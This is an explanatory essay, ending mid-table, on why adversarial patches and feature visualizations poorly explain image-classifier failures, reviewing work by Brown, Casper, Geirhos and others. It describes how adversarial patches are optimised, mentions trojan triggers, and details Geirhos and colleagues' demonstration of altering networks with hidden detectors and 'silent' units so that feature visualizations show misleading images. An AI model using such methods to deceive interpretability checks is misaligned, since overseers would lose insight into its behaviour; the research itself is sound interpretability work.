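# Why machine-generated features are hard to interpret as explanations of a neural network's failures

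## What machine-generated features are and why they do not explain a failure by themselves

A machine-generated feature, also called a synthetic feature, is an input pattern that an optimisation program produces to cause a chosen response in a neural network. It can be a small picture, a texture or a string of text. People make such features to attack networks and to study them. Even when a pattern reliably makes a network fail, researchers have found it hard to infer from the pattern what the network gets wrong. People often cannot describe what the pattern shows, and when they can, the network may be responding to something else in it.

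Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which take an image and return a class from a fixed list, along with a confidence for each class on the list. Most of the networks in this research learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including bees, flies and toasters. To classify an image, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Each activation is the output of one unit (a "neuron") and rises when the input contains whatever that unit has learned to respond to. The network learns these responses in training without an engineer choosing them, so anyone who wants to know why a classifier mistook one object for another has to work out afterwards what its units respond to.

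### Adversarial examples, patches and visualizations

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In the classic kind, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and the classifier changes its answer, often with high confidence. The photograph's true class is called the source class. If the attacker aims for a particular wrong answer, that answer is the target class. More than a decade of work on defences has not removed the weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how attackers kept breaking new defences by adapting to them. Adversarial training, which means training the network on such images, does resist these attacks, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

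These tiny changes are hard to learn from because they look like random or faintly textured noise even when magnified enough for a person to see. An adversarial patch is visible without magnification. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the technique in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), where the patch is a small image that an attacker optimises once and can then place anywhere in a scene. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the same network returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

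Feature visualization starts from a unit in the network and does not require a mistake. A program searches for an image that activates the chosen unit as strongly as possible, and people look at the image to learn what the unit responds to. If the unit is the output for a whole class, such as "fly", the image shows what pushes the network towards that answer, with no source class involved. These images can also be hard to make out. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) observe in *VITAL* that traditional methods often produce artifacts or repetitive patterns.

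In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) compare two patches meant to make a standard classifier mistake bees for flies. They made the first by optimising its pixels directly, and it showed a fine, busy pattern with no coherent object. They made the second, which they call a feature-level adversary, by changing the internal activations of an image generator, a network that produces pictures. It showed coloured circles, which a person can interpret more easily, since coloured balls seem to make a bee look like a fly to the network. A claim like this about what in a feature the network responds to is a *reading* of the feature.

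### What an explanation of a failure has to do

The patch alone shows that something in it moves the network towards "fly" when the patch is placed in a picture of a bee. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote much of the work on this problem, said in an interview (Filan, 2023) that even "this fools the network" is a kind of interpretation, though not a particularly rich one. It applies only to this patch and does not indicate which other objects might cause the same mistake.

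An explanation has to name a feature, a context and a wrong output. Casper and colleagues write, for example, "Bee ∧ Traffic Light → Fly", meaning that the network answers "fly" when it sees a bee together with a traffic light. When they optimised patches to turn traffic lights into flies, the patches differed from those that turn bees into flies, so a feature that causes this error with bees may not cause it in other contexts.

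The explanation also has to predict unseen failures. The 2021 paper grounds interpretability in the ability to predict which combinations of natural objects will make a model fail. If the coloured-ball reading is right, pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee should push the answer towards "fly", and it did in the case the researchers show. Filan draws a parallel with Go, where some colleagues of his trained an adversary that beat the best programs, although a beginner could beat the adversary after a day or two of teaching. A decent player could watch the adversary and copy its strategy. Someone who can do that has presumably understood something about the programs it beat.

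This standard is modest because it covers what the network will do but not why. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) found that pictures of cats make a classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and attributed this to a bias in the training photographs. They also found that the classifier equates red and orange cars with fiddler crabs, which they attributed to the internal representation it happened to form. Both failures can be described by a feature, a context and a wrong output, but they would probably need different repairs.

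### The argument in three premises

The 2022 paper opens with an argument that synthetic features do not meet this standard, and *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) restates it more briefly.

The argument starts from the premise that people often find synthetic features difficult to describe. A feature is describable if someone can put it into words that would let another person pick it out or recreate it. The noise-like perturbations plainly fail this test, and so does the busy bee patch. Without a description, a person has no object to name, nothing to look for in other pictures and no prediction to test. But the premise doesn't cover every synthetic feature, and it concerns particular methods at a particular time. Casper told Filan that patches had become much easier to interpret as image generators improved, going from strange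 high-frequency patterns around 2017 to features that blend convincingly into a scene. Synthetic features could become easier still to describe.

Better generators help less with the next premise, that a feature fools the network through what people see in it. Even if everyone agrees on what a feature shows, the authors argue, it is unclear without additional testing whether the feature works through what people can interpret or through "hidden motifs", meaning anything in the feature that affects the network but is missing from the person's reading. In the bee patch, a hidden motif might be a fine texture on the balls, or the way their edges meet the background. The optimiser's main task was to raise the network's confidence in "fly". Constraints on the look of the image can make balls more likely than noise, but they do not guarantee that the balls are responsible for the increase in confidence.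 The 2021 paper raised this doubt about its own patches, remarking that it is easy to develop an interpretation but hard to show that it leads to a useful understanding of the network.

As its last premise, the 2022 paper claims that real-world failures are often due to unusual natural features or unusual combinations of them, so synthesised features are less relevant because they lie outside the distribution of natural features.

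The premises about description and hidden motifs are enough to show that a machine-generated feature supplies a hypothesis about a failure but does not yet explain it. The feature proves that the failure is possible and, if the feature can be described, suggests a cause to test. The premise about natural features raises the separate concern that even a correct account of a synthetic feature might describe a mistake that never happens outside a laboratory.

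### The objection that synthesised features are unnatural

Both papers base their claim about natural failures on *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019). The team downloaded large numbers of photographs belonging to 200 ImageNet classes, removed every one that a standard classifier got right, and hand-picked clear pictures from the rest, which left 7,500 unmodified photographs. A different network, not used in the selection, got about 2% of them right, while the researchers estimate human accuracy at roughly 90%. The 2% figure applies to networks of that time. The more lasting finding is that the team could describe many of the mistakes in ordinary words. For example, classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails.

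Natural failures are plentiful, and different networks share them. But the collection includes only photographs that a network had got wrong, so we cannot use it to tell how common such photographs are or how they compare in number with other causes of error. The evidence supports little more than the claim that natural failures occur often. To show that they make up most failures, someone would have to count failures in systems that people actually use.

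Evidence about attackers supports the same conclusion, though it tells us little about accidental failures. Optimisers usually find adversarial features by computing gradients, but *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that actual attackers use simple tactics. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks reputed to be "real-world" and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice. Casper and colleagues (2021) mention one crude tactic that people have used, which is to insert other images into pornographic pictures to get them past content filters.

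There is also direct evidence that synthetic features can fool a classifier in cases where natural ones rarely do. In the 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues tried 100 pairings of a clothing item as the source class and a traffic-related object as the target class. Their synthetic patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half of the source images. Only one of the 1,000 natural images they tried as patches did so. Natural patches worked considerably better between related classes, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their search method may explain the shortfall. Still, if a synthetic patch makes the classifier label a sweatshirt as a fire engine, that is weak evidence that any real object would do the same.

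In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues concede that synthesised features are not real inputs and that this limits realism, but they add that the same property helps in searching for failures that the available data do not induce. A test set can expose only mistakes on the images it contains, and tools that analyse a network's decisions on a given dataset have the same limit. The clearest example is a trojan, a fault that someone has deliberately trained into a network. A dataset-based method can find it only if the dataset contains the trigger, the input feature that sets it off. An optimiser needs no example of the trigger and may build something like it from scratch.

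Searching among natural images has the same limitation. The 2022 method searches 265,457 of them and, as the paper acknowledges, cannot find a feature that the pool lacks. The method also depends on synthesis, since it begins with synthetic patches and then selects natural images that produce similar activations in the network. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), realistic images do not necessarily make effective explanations, and a feature visualization may have to depart from natural images to reveal spurious features, the cues a network relies on although they are incidental to the class.

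Natural images also leave the cause of a failure uncertain. In one of the 2022 attacks, meant to make the network mistake a redbone (a breed of dog) for a vizsla (another breed), the search returned a coherent set of photographs with brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Each of these features appeared in several photographs, and the authors could not tell by looking which ones mattered.

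The reply seems right to defend synthesis as a way to find failures, though synthesis may also miss some. The 2022 team got about as good results from 4 synthetic patches as from 64, probably because the patches were redundant, and they warn that redundant patches may overlook other weaknesses. Whether a failure found this way matters outside the laboratory depends largely on whether a hidden motif in the patch causes it. If the coloured balls cause the failure, round colourful things near bees are a risk, and it hardly matters that the patch resembles nothing in nature. If a hidden motif causes it, the failure may be just as real, but nobody knows which natural scenes contain the motif.

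### Whether it works, whether people can describe it, and whether the description is the cause

There are three separate questions about a feature: whether it makes the network fail, whether people can describe it, and whether the part they describe causes the failure. Evidence on one is easy to mistake for evidence on another. To test whether the feature makes the network fail, a researcher inserts it into many images and counts the wrong answers. Testing whether people can describe it requires human subjects. To test whether the described part is the cause, a researcher has to recreate that part without the rest of the feature, or change it while leaving the rest alone, and record how the network's answer changes.

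The toaster sticker fools classifiers very well, but describing what it looks like does not explain why. Resembling the target is evidently not enough. When Brown and colleagues inserted a picture of a real toaster instead, it did much worse than the patches. Casper and colleagues got a similar result in 2021 when they used natural images of the target class as patches, which raised the network's average confidence in that class to only 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brown's team believe that their patch is far more salient to the network than any real object, which may well be true but is a hypothesis. They also disguised patches as a tie-dye peace sign, and these kept much of their effect. "A tie-dye peace sign" describes such a sticker accurately but does not explain why a classifier would answer "toaster".

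People's confidence in their description of a feature is not a reliable sign that the description is accurate. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) sorts features from large vision models by how confidently and how accurately people name them, and shows examples of every combination, including features that people name confidently but incorrectly.

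## How the features are made and where their appearance comes from

An optimised patch's appearance depends partly on the network under attack and partly on choices people made before the optimiser started. They chose a starting image, decided what the optimiser could change, and added penalties for kinds of image they did not want. We need to know how much of the bee patch came from those choices before we treat its coloured balls as evidence about the classifier.

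### The optimisation, step by step

Brown and colleagues made their toaster patch with a loop that later methods share. A program starts with an initial patch and picks a random photograph from a training set. It rotates and scales the patch by random amounts and inserts it at a random place in the photograph. The classifier processes the combined picture, and the program computes a loss, a number that is high when the classifier has little confidence in the target class. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly brighter or darker. It adjusts the pixels slightly to lower the loss, then repeats these steps with other photographs, positions and rotations.

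Their objective, in symbols, is

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *ŷ* is the target class, and *A* is the operation that transforms the patch by *t* and inserts it into photograph *x* at location *l*. 𝔼 is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations, so a patch that works against only one background scores badly. The formula has no term for what the patch looks like.

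In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, the 2021 paper with the bee patches, Casper and colleagues keep this loop, but their optimiser adjusts δ, the alteration to the activations of the image generator (here one called BigGAN), instead of the patch's pixels. Their objective is

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big[C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big]+L_{\text{reg}}\big[A(x,\delta,t,l)\big]\Big]$$

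*C* is the classifier and *y*<sub>targ</sub> the target class. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target. It falls from about 4.6 at 1% confidence to 0.7 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so minimising it is the same as maximising Brown's quantity. The second term is a penalty on the appearance of the result. It always includes total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is high for speckled images and low for smooth ones.

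The patch covers a sixteenth of the photograph. During the optimisation, the program also shifts the patch's colours, blurs it, adds noise, and changes its angle and perspective, to imitate the varying conditions a printed patch would meet. These transformations probably affect how the patch looks, because detail that vanishes under a slight blur cannot reliably lower the loss.

The team tried two other ways of inserting a feature, though square patches generally worked best. A "region" attack replaces a square block of the generator's internal activations, which changes part of the generated scene. A "generalized patch" attack then cuts out the pixels that changed most, whatever shape they form, and overlays them on other images.

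### Terms that disguise the target

A patch that makes a classifier answer "fly" by looking like a fly teaches little. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted patches that a person could describe easily but that did not resemble the target class. They called such patches disguised, and they extended the penalty to encourage them:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a)=\lambda_1\,TV(a)+\lambda_2\,F(q)+\lambda_3\,H(q)-\lambda_4\,T(q)$$

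Here *q* is the patch taken from the attacked image *a* and resized to stand alone, and each λ is a weight that the researchers set. The first term is total variation again. *F(q)* comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real photographs from generated ones, and is low when the discriminator classifies the patch as real. The last two terms use a second classifier, *C′*. *H(q)* is the entropy of its output, which is low when *C′* assigns nearly all its confidence to one class, so this term rewards patches that look like some definite thing, though nothing in the objective specifies which thing. *T(q)* is the cross-entropy loss of *C′* for the target class. It has a minus sign, so it rewards patches for which *C′* has low confidence in that class.

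This formula measures appearance entirely through network outputs, which are only a proxy for human judgement. The team got more interpretable results when *C′* was an adversarially trained classifier, which they relate to earlier findings that such networks learn representations closer to human ones.

The disguise can also hide the cause of the failure. One of their patches, whose target is "pufferfish", looks to the researchers like a crane (the bird), and the network classifies it as one when the patch fills the whole image. But its colours and pattern also resemble a pufferfish's, and the researchers suspect that when the patch shrinks to the size at which it is used, the fine crane-like detail fades and the pufferfish-like pattern remains. If so, "a crane makes the network answer pufferfish" would be the wrong explanation of the failure, even though it describes the patch well. They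 add that pufferfish features are much easier to notice in a patch after learning the target.

### Priors, from weak to strong

A prior is a constraint built into the generating method that favours some kinds of image over others. Brown's basic method has almost no prior apart from the random transformations. A total variation penalty adds a weak one by favouring smooth images.

The usual way of making feature visualizations, which the software library Lucent implements, represents the image as a sum of waves (a Fourier basis) and lets the optimiser adjust the waves. The waves can still represent any picture, but using them changes which pictures the optimiser reaches first and dampens fine-grained noise. As Görgün and colleagues describe it, a method called MACO restricts the search further by fixing the strength of each wave to that of a typical image. The optimiser can then change only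 the phases, which determine how the waves line up. In their tests, neither method removed the repetitive patterns on modern networks.

Another option is a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. The optimiser changes the network's weights. Nearby coordinates give similar colours, so the resulting images tend to have smooth contours and regular shapes.

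Image generators provide a much stronger prior because they were trained on real photographs and mostly produce images of objects and scenes. Casper and colleagues alter a generator's inner activations, so their patches can differ from anything it would ordinarily produce, but the generator's remaining layers still produce the image. Brown and colleagues constrained the appearance of their camouflaged patches further by keeping every pixel within a fixed distance ε of a picture they had chosen. If a person recognises that picture in the patch, the resemblance comes from the researchers' choice.

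*VITAL*, the method of Görgün and colleagues, takes its prior from real photographs in a different way. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds across a set of reference photographs, such as training images of one class. It then optimises an image to produce a similar distribution of responses, rather than to activate a unit as strongly as possible. A repetitive pattern scores badly because it produces too many high responses. However, a prior drawn from natural images also includes whatever usually accompanies the feature. Photographs of birds often contain grass, for example, so matching all their responses equally would put grass into the visualization of a unit that responds only to beaks. VITAL therefore weights each response by its estimated relevance to the unit under study.

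Less obvious settings can also change how a visualization looks, even when the network stays the same. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used 512 optimisation steps for some visualizations and 6 or 32 for others, choosing whichever looked best. They say there is no principled way to decide when to stop. When they turned off the random transformations that Lucent normally applies, the visualizations changed substantially.

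### What the generator and the disguise terms contributed

Casper and colleagues measured the effect of each component by comparing seven versions of their patch attack. The full version used the generator and all three disguise terms. Three versions each left out one term, one kept the generator without any of the terms, and one kept the terms but optimised pixels directly. The seventh optimised pixels directly without any of the terms. It was essentially Brown's method, except that, like the other six, it kept the total variation penalty and started from an image produced by the generator.

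For each version, they generated patches for random target classes until they had 250 that passed a disguise test. A patch passed if the classifier did not assign it to the target class when given the patch alone. They then inserted each of these patches into 100 photographs and averaged the classifier's confidence in the target class.

The pixel-level version was the least effective at fooling the classifier and had the third-lowest rate of passing the disguise test. Its weakness at fooling the classifier is surprising because every image a generator can produce is also an arrangement of pixels, so an ideal search over pixels could do at least as well on the same objective. The generator probably makes good patches easier to find. Among some of the other versions, stronger attacks were less well disguised, and the weights on the disguise terms control this trade-off.

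The comparison is less informative about whether people can interpret the patches. The team measured realism by the confidence of another classifier, Inception-v3, in whatever label it gave a patch. The full version and the version without the discriminator term scored best, which suggests that this term, meant to make patches look real, added little to the others. But a classifier's confidence is a doubtful measure of how realistic a patch looks to people, because classifiers also label strange images confidently. The researchers also inspected the patches and judged those from the full version the best disguised.

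Some of the pixel-level patches had a "veneer-like resemblance" to ordinary objects, left over from the generated picture where the optimisation began. Anyone who described that resemblance would have been describing the starting image. The optimiser leaves parts of an image nearly unchanged if changing them does not affect the loss, and these parts can be the most recognisable ones. *VITAL* partly remedies this by recording where the gradients were large during optimisation and making the rest of the image transparent. This removes the areas the optimiser hardly changed, but it does not show which property of the remaining areas matters.

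### The readability dilemma

The optimiser tends to produce images that nobody can interpret unless the prior is strong, but a strong prior also supplies part of what people interpret. Görgün and colleagues object to generator-based visualization for this reason, since they find it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. *Fill in the blanks* (2024) makes the same point, noting that generators are themselves deep networks, so their pictures are hard to treat as features learned by the original one.

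The bee patch reflects both the generator and the classifier. The generator is probably the reason the patch contains distinct round objects at all, since it would draw objects whatever classifier it was attacking. The classifier is more likely the reason those objects are coloured balls rather than, say, cups, because its gradients steered the search. The balls therefore show that, among the pictures this search could easily reach, ones with coloured balls raised the classifier's confidence in "fly". But if the classifier responds to a particular sheen, and the generator draws that sheen most readily on balls, the patch will contain balls even though their shape has no effect on the classifier.

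Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, argue for weak priors. Their program starts from a random image and adjusts it until the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability. It then changes the pixels directly to raise the score of one class, while penalising large differences between adjacent pixels and randomly shifting and rotating the image to discourage adversarial noise. They avoid the Fourier basis because, in their tests, it made the images less representative of natural members of the class. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes their entry to that contest, in which they concede that stronger priors could make features easier to recognise. They still prefer weak priors, to avoid artefacts that "look sensible" but may not reflect what the model has learned.

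Their worry is reasonable, since people may not question a convincing picture of the wrong thing, which is a risk that noise doesn't pose. But their method also involves choices that affect how the features look, including the pixel penalty and the transformations. It had trouble with subtle features, because maximising the score for a class tended to bring out that class's strong natural features and obscure weaker ones, including planted faults. They changed the objective for the contest, but some of the problem remained.

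The argument for strong priors is that a feature should suggest a testable prediction. The pixel-level bee patch may come more purely from the classifier, but only the generator-based patch suggests an object to test. Some contest entries relied on priors even more. One, called FEUD, first optimised a rough image of the suspected trigger, then used a vision-language model to describe it in words, and finally had a diffusion model (another kind of image generator) redraw it from the rough image and the description. The organisers thought its pictures were the most realistic of the entries. But if the description is wrong, the diffusion model will produce a realistic picture of the wrong object.

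Which side is right depends on whether someone tests the interpretation of the image. If they do, a strong prior does fairly little harm, because the generator makes the image interpretable and the test can reject an interpretation that came from the generator. Even then, a strong prior can make a search miss failures. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the quality of the generator ultimately limits their attack, and a failure that depends on something the generator cannot draw may never appear in its patches. Tagade and Rumbelow's concern is much more serious when the image itself is the final evidence, as in a figure meant to show what a unit detects.

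### Visualizations unrelated to ordinary behaviour

A prior can add things to an image that the network does not need. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a visualization can even display something unrelated to how the network handles natural images.

They began by altering networks on purpose. In Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, they took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier that separates natural images from the synthetic ones that arise during feature visualization. Its output *z* is 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. If *d* and *f* are the activations of the donut and feather units, the new unit computes

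$$A=\max(0,\;d-kz)+\max(0,\;f+kz-k)$$

where *k* is a constant at least as large as either activation. For a natural image the first part becomes zero and the second equals *f*, so the new unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image the first part equals *d* and the second becomes zero. A person who runs feature visualization on this unit therefore gets a donut, although the unit ignores donuts in photographs.

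The detector was right on 99.49% of test images because visualizations look unlike photographs at every step. The researchers applied the same manipulation to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a further change, they made the units' visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

A second method, which needed no detector, relied on the fact that visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The team added "silent" units with a threshold above the level that natural images reach, so these units stay at zero on photographs but determine the picture that visualization produces. In a ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the team made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. Both methods also worked on an adversarially trained network, where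 the silent units reduced accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points.

Such deception requires access to the network and a motive, and the authors present it as a proof of concept. They also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They reasoned that if a visualization of the "cat" output shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. They made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes and compared their activations with those of photographs, layer by layer, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether the same units rank high in both cases. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

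The score stayed near zero through the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations from photographs of a class were about as similar to those from its visualization as to those from photographs of unrelated classes. Similarity rose only in the last third. The team accepts that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but the mismatch extended into layers that other researchers have said respond to parts of objects. A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might behave this way, so the team tried two other collections of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, activations from photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than activations from the visualizations were to those from ImageNet photographs.

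This is fairly strong evidence against one widely used visualization method on one network. Tagade and Rumbelow, responding to an earlier version of the paper, reported that their weak-prior images do much better. On ResNet-18, their image for "mosquito net" had an average correlation of 0.61 with natural activations, against 0.33 for the standard Fourier-based method. For "Alaskan malamute" the figures were 0.53 and 0.22. Across 11 classes their images averaged 0.54, slightly more than the 0.50 for real photographs of the same class. But they had tuned their random transformations to increase this similarity, which partly explains the high scores. They also compared each image with the average activation over 100 photographs, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared images in pairs.

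Even a perfect score would not settle the question of hidden motifs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows standing on grass. A visualization with a realistic cow on grass would activate the network much as the photographs do, and people would still conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum can guarantee

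The same authors ask whether a better method of this kind could ever be guaranteed to work. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that visualization works perfectly and gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. The user can then apply any rule to predict *f(x)* for a new image *x*, and the authors measure the error at the image where the prediction is worst.

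A user who ignores the images and always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest values can never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit, there is another function *f′* with the same highest and lowest images and the same two values, but for which the prediction is somewhere wrong by at least

$$\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

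This holds because knowing where a function reaches its maximum reveals little about its values elsewhere. For example, two units could both respond most strongly to the same picture of a feather, while one also responds nearly as strongly to donuts. According to a second theorem, there is no guarantee that the user can even tell whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or the minimum.

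Both theorems cover arbitrary functions, neural networks, functions made of linear pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the guaranteed error in the first theorem drops to a quarter of the range. A known limit on how fast the function can change helps with the second, coarser question if the limit is tight enough. Full guarantees appear only in trivial cases, such as constant functions and straight lines with a single input. The paper also lists networks that minimise their training error, but its definition excludes very little because it requires only that the network be optimal for some possible set of data.

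These worst-case results show that misleading cases exist. The authors don't establish how often ordinary training produces them, but they point out that the counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly learn. The theorems also don't rule out that people can predict the behaviour of particular units better than chance, as they do in some experiments. Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness, because two models can perform identically on every test image and differ on the next one. That seems correct, and it is a reason not to rely on either kind of evidence alone.

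### From visualizations to patches that cause errors

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues studied images that fill the whole input and that people use to explain how a unit handles ordinary photographs. Their paper doesn't weaken the main use of an adversarial patch, which is to show that a classifier can fail. If the classifier labels photographs of bees as "fly" whenever the patch is present, those labels are errors whether or not the patch activates the same units as a real fly.

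Patches can also carry information that class visualizations lack, because photographs of the source class are used in the optimisation. Casper and colleagues visualized the "bee" and "fly" outputs and found little in the "fly" images that resembled a traffic light. Their patches had also suggested that a blue object would make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, but their visualizations of "African elephant" were no bluer than those of "Indian elephant". They examined only six images per class and judged them by eye, so this is suggestive at best. Their explanation is that similar classes share most of their features, so a picture of what is typical of one class does not show which features would make the network mistake the other class for it.

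Interpretations of patches are more vulnerable to the criticism. In principle, someone could build a circuit that recognises optimised patches and makes the network give a wrong answer. These patches would cause real errors that no natural object would reproduce. An unaltered network might do something similar by accident if the patch makes it answer "fly" through units that traffic lights barely activate. For patches, the useful comparison is therefore between the activations for a bee with the patch and those for a bee with the natural object named in the interpretation. The 2022 method of searching for natural patches already relies on a related comparison.

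The theoretical argument seems to carry over with little change. Let *g(p)* be the classifier's average confidence in "fly" when someone inserts patch *p* into photographs of bees. The optimiser finds a patch for which *g* is high, but this alone gives almost no information about *g* for a photograph of a traffic light. The theorems do not strictly prove this for *g*, because *g* is an average over photographs and the misleading alternative to it would have to be one too. In practice, the researcher can also insert the photograph of the traffic light and measure *g* directly, an option the theorems leave out.

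## Whether people can describe the features

Someone has to look at the patch and describe it as a "traffic light", or at least "coloured balls", before anyone can paste a traffic light into a picture of a bee. Most of the relevant experiments used feature visualizations rather than adversarial patches, and many asked people to match or predict something without describing it.

### What counts as a description

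To count as describable, a feature needs words that let another person pick it out or recreate it. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, found a way to measure the picking out. They worked with groups of photographs that a network had formed without human labels. In their test, a participant reads a short description of a group, sees two new photographs, and chooses the one that belongs to the group. The describability of the group, under that description, is the participants' average accuracy:

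$$C(X,D)=\mathbb{E}\big[z=h(D,x_z,x_{1-z})\big]$$

Here *X* is the group and *D* is its description. Photograph *x*<sub>0</sub> belongs to the group, *x*<sub>1</sub> does not, and *z* is a coin toss (0 or 1) that sets their order. The participant's guess at *z* is *h*. The bracket equals 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A low score for one description can mean that the photographs have nothing in common that people can grasp, or only that the description was poor.

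People can recognise a feature without putting it into words. To measure recognition, Laina and colleagues showed participants example photographs from the group instead of a description. For the groups that matched ImageNet classes least, participants chose correctly 72% of the time with one grouping method and 90% with another. For groups that matched only a little better, accuracy was about 94%. But in these trials the wrong photograph came from anywhere in the collection. When it came from the most similar other group, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. How well a description works presumably also depends on the alternatives. "Coloured balls" would distinguish the bee patch from photographs of dogs, but not from other patches with balls in them.

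If a patch shows a texture somewhere between tree bark and wet sand, a person might reliably recognise it in new pictures but lack the words to describe it. That could change once somebody thinks of a good comparison, so whether a texture can be described depends on the people and their vocabulary as well as on the image.

Suppose one person calls a patch "billiard balls" and another calls it "balloons". The patch is describable if either phrase would lead a third person to it. But the two descriptions still lead to different hypotheses to test, one that billiard balls will fool the network and the other that balloons will.

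Recreating a feature from a description is harder than using the description to pick it out. "The busy one" is enough to distinguish the pixel-level bee patch from the one with coloured balls, but nobody could use those words to make a similar patch or find a natural object that resembles it. An explanation of a failure needs a description that people could use in these ways.

Realism is a separate matter. A plain grid of red and green stripes looks like nothing in nature but is easy to describe.

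### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people can use visualizations to predict what a network will respond to. They used Inception-V1 and a popular visualization method from 2017. Each "unit" was a channel, which is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. They averaged the activations across each set.

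In the first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network saw reference images for 45 units, nine that activated each unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit strongly. With synthetic references they were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With natural photographs as references they were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident with the natural photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without references they did little better than chance.

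A second experiment, with ten experts and thirteen lay people, covered 80 units and varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants chose correctly 64% of the time if the image was synthetic and 73% if it was natural. With all eighteen reference images, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. The lay people did about as well as the experts. In the first experiment, units that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

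Synthetic images evidently carry information about what a unit responds to. However, the researchers chose new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range to get the best possible performance, and people would probably do worse on ordinary pairs. The natural references also had an advantage because they were the same kind of image as the photographs people judged. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly in the case of feature visualization, that people want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images, so a method that helps less with those images is less useful.

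The more important limitation is that participants did not have to describe the features. They could succeed by matching colours or outlines without forming any idea of what the unit detects. The researchers write that participants' correct answers often surprised them, for reasons they could not identify. In conversations afterwards, participants called some visualizations intuitive but said others matched no concept they could understand. Four said their first gut feeling was more reliable. Participants could apparently predict a unit's response to some extent without being able to describe the feature.

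### Finding the part that matters

A reading is a claim about which part of a picture affects the network, but people could pass the 2020 test without knowing which part does. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so someone who wrongly believes that an eye-detecting unit responds to whole faces will still choose the right photograph. Supporters of feature visualization have argued that synthetic images avoid this problem because they isolate what causes the response.

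Much the same team tested that argument in Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies of each. They covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy, placing it where it reduced the activation most in one and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly, so they had to judge which square hid the part of the photograph that contributed more to the activation.

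The researchers recruited 50 crowdworkers for each of five conditions and tested units from nine layers. Four groups each saw nine reference images: synthetic images, natural photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The fifth group saw no references.

| What participants saw | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
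| Natural, mixed or blurred references | 66–67% |
| No references | 60% |

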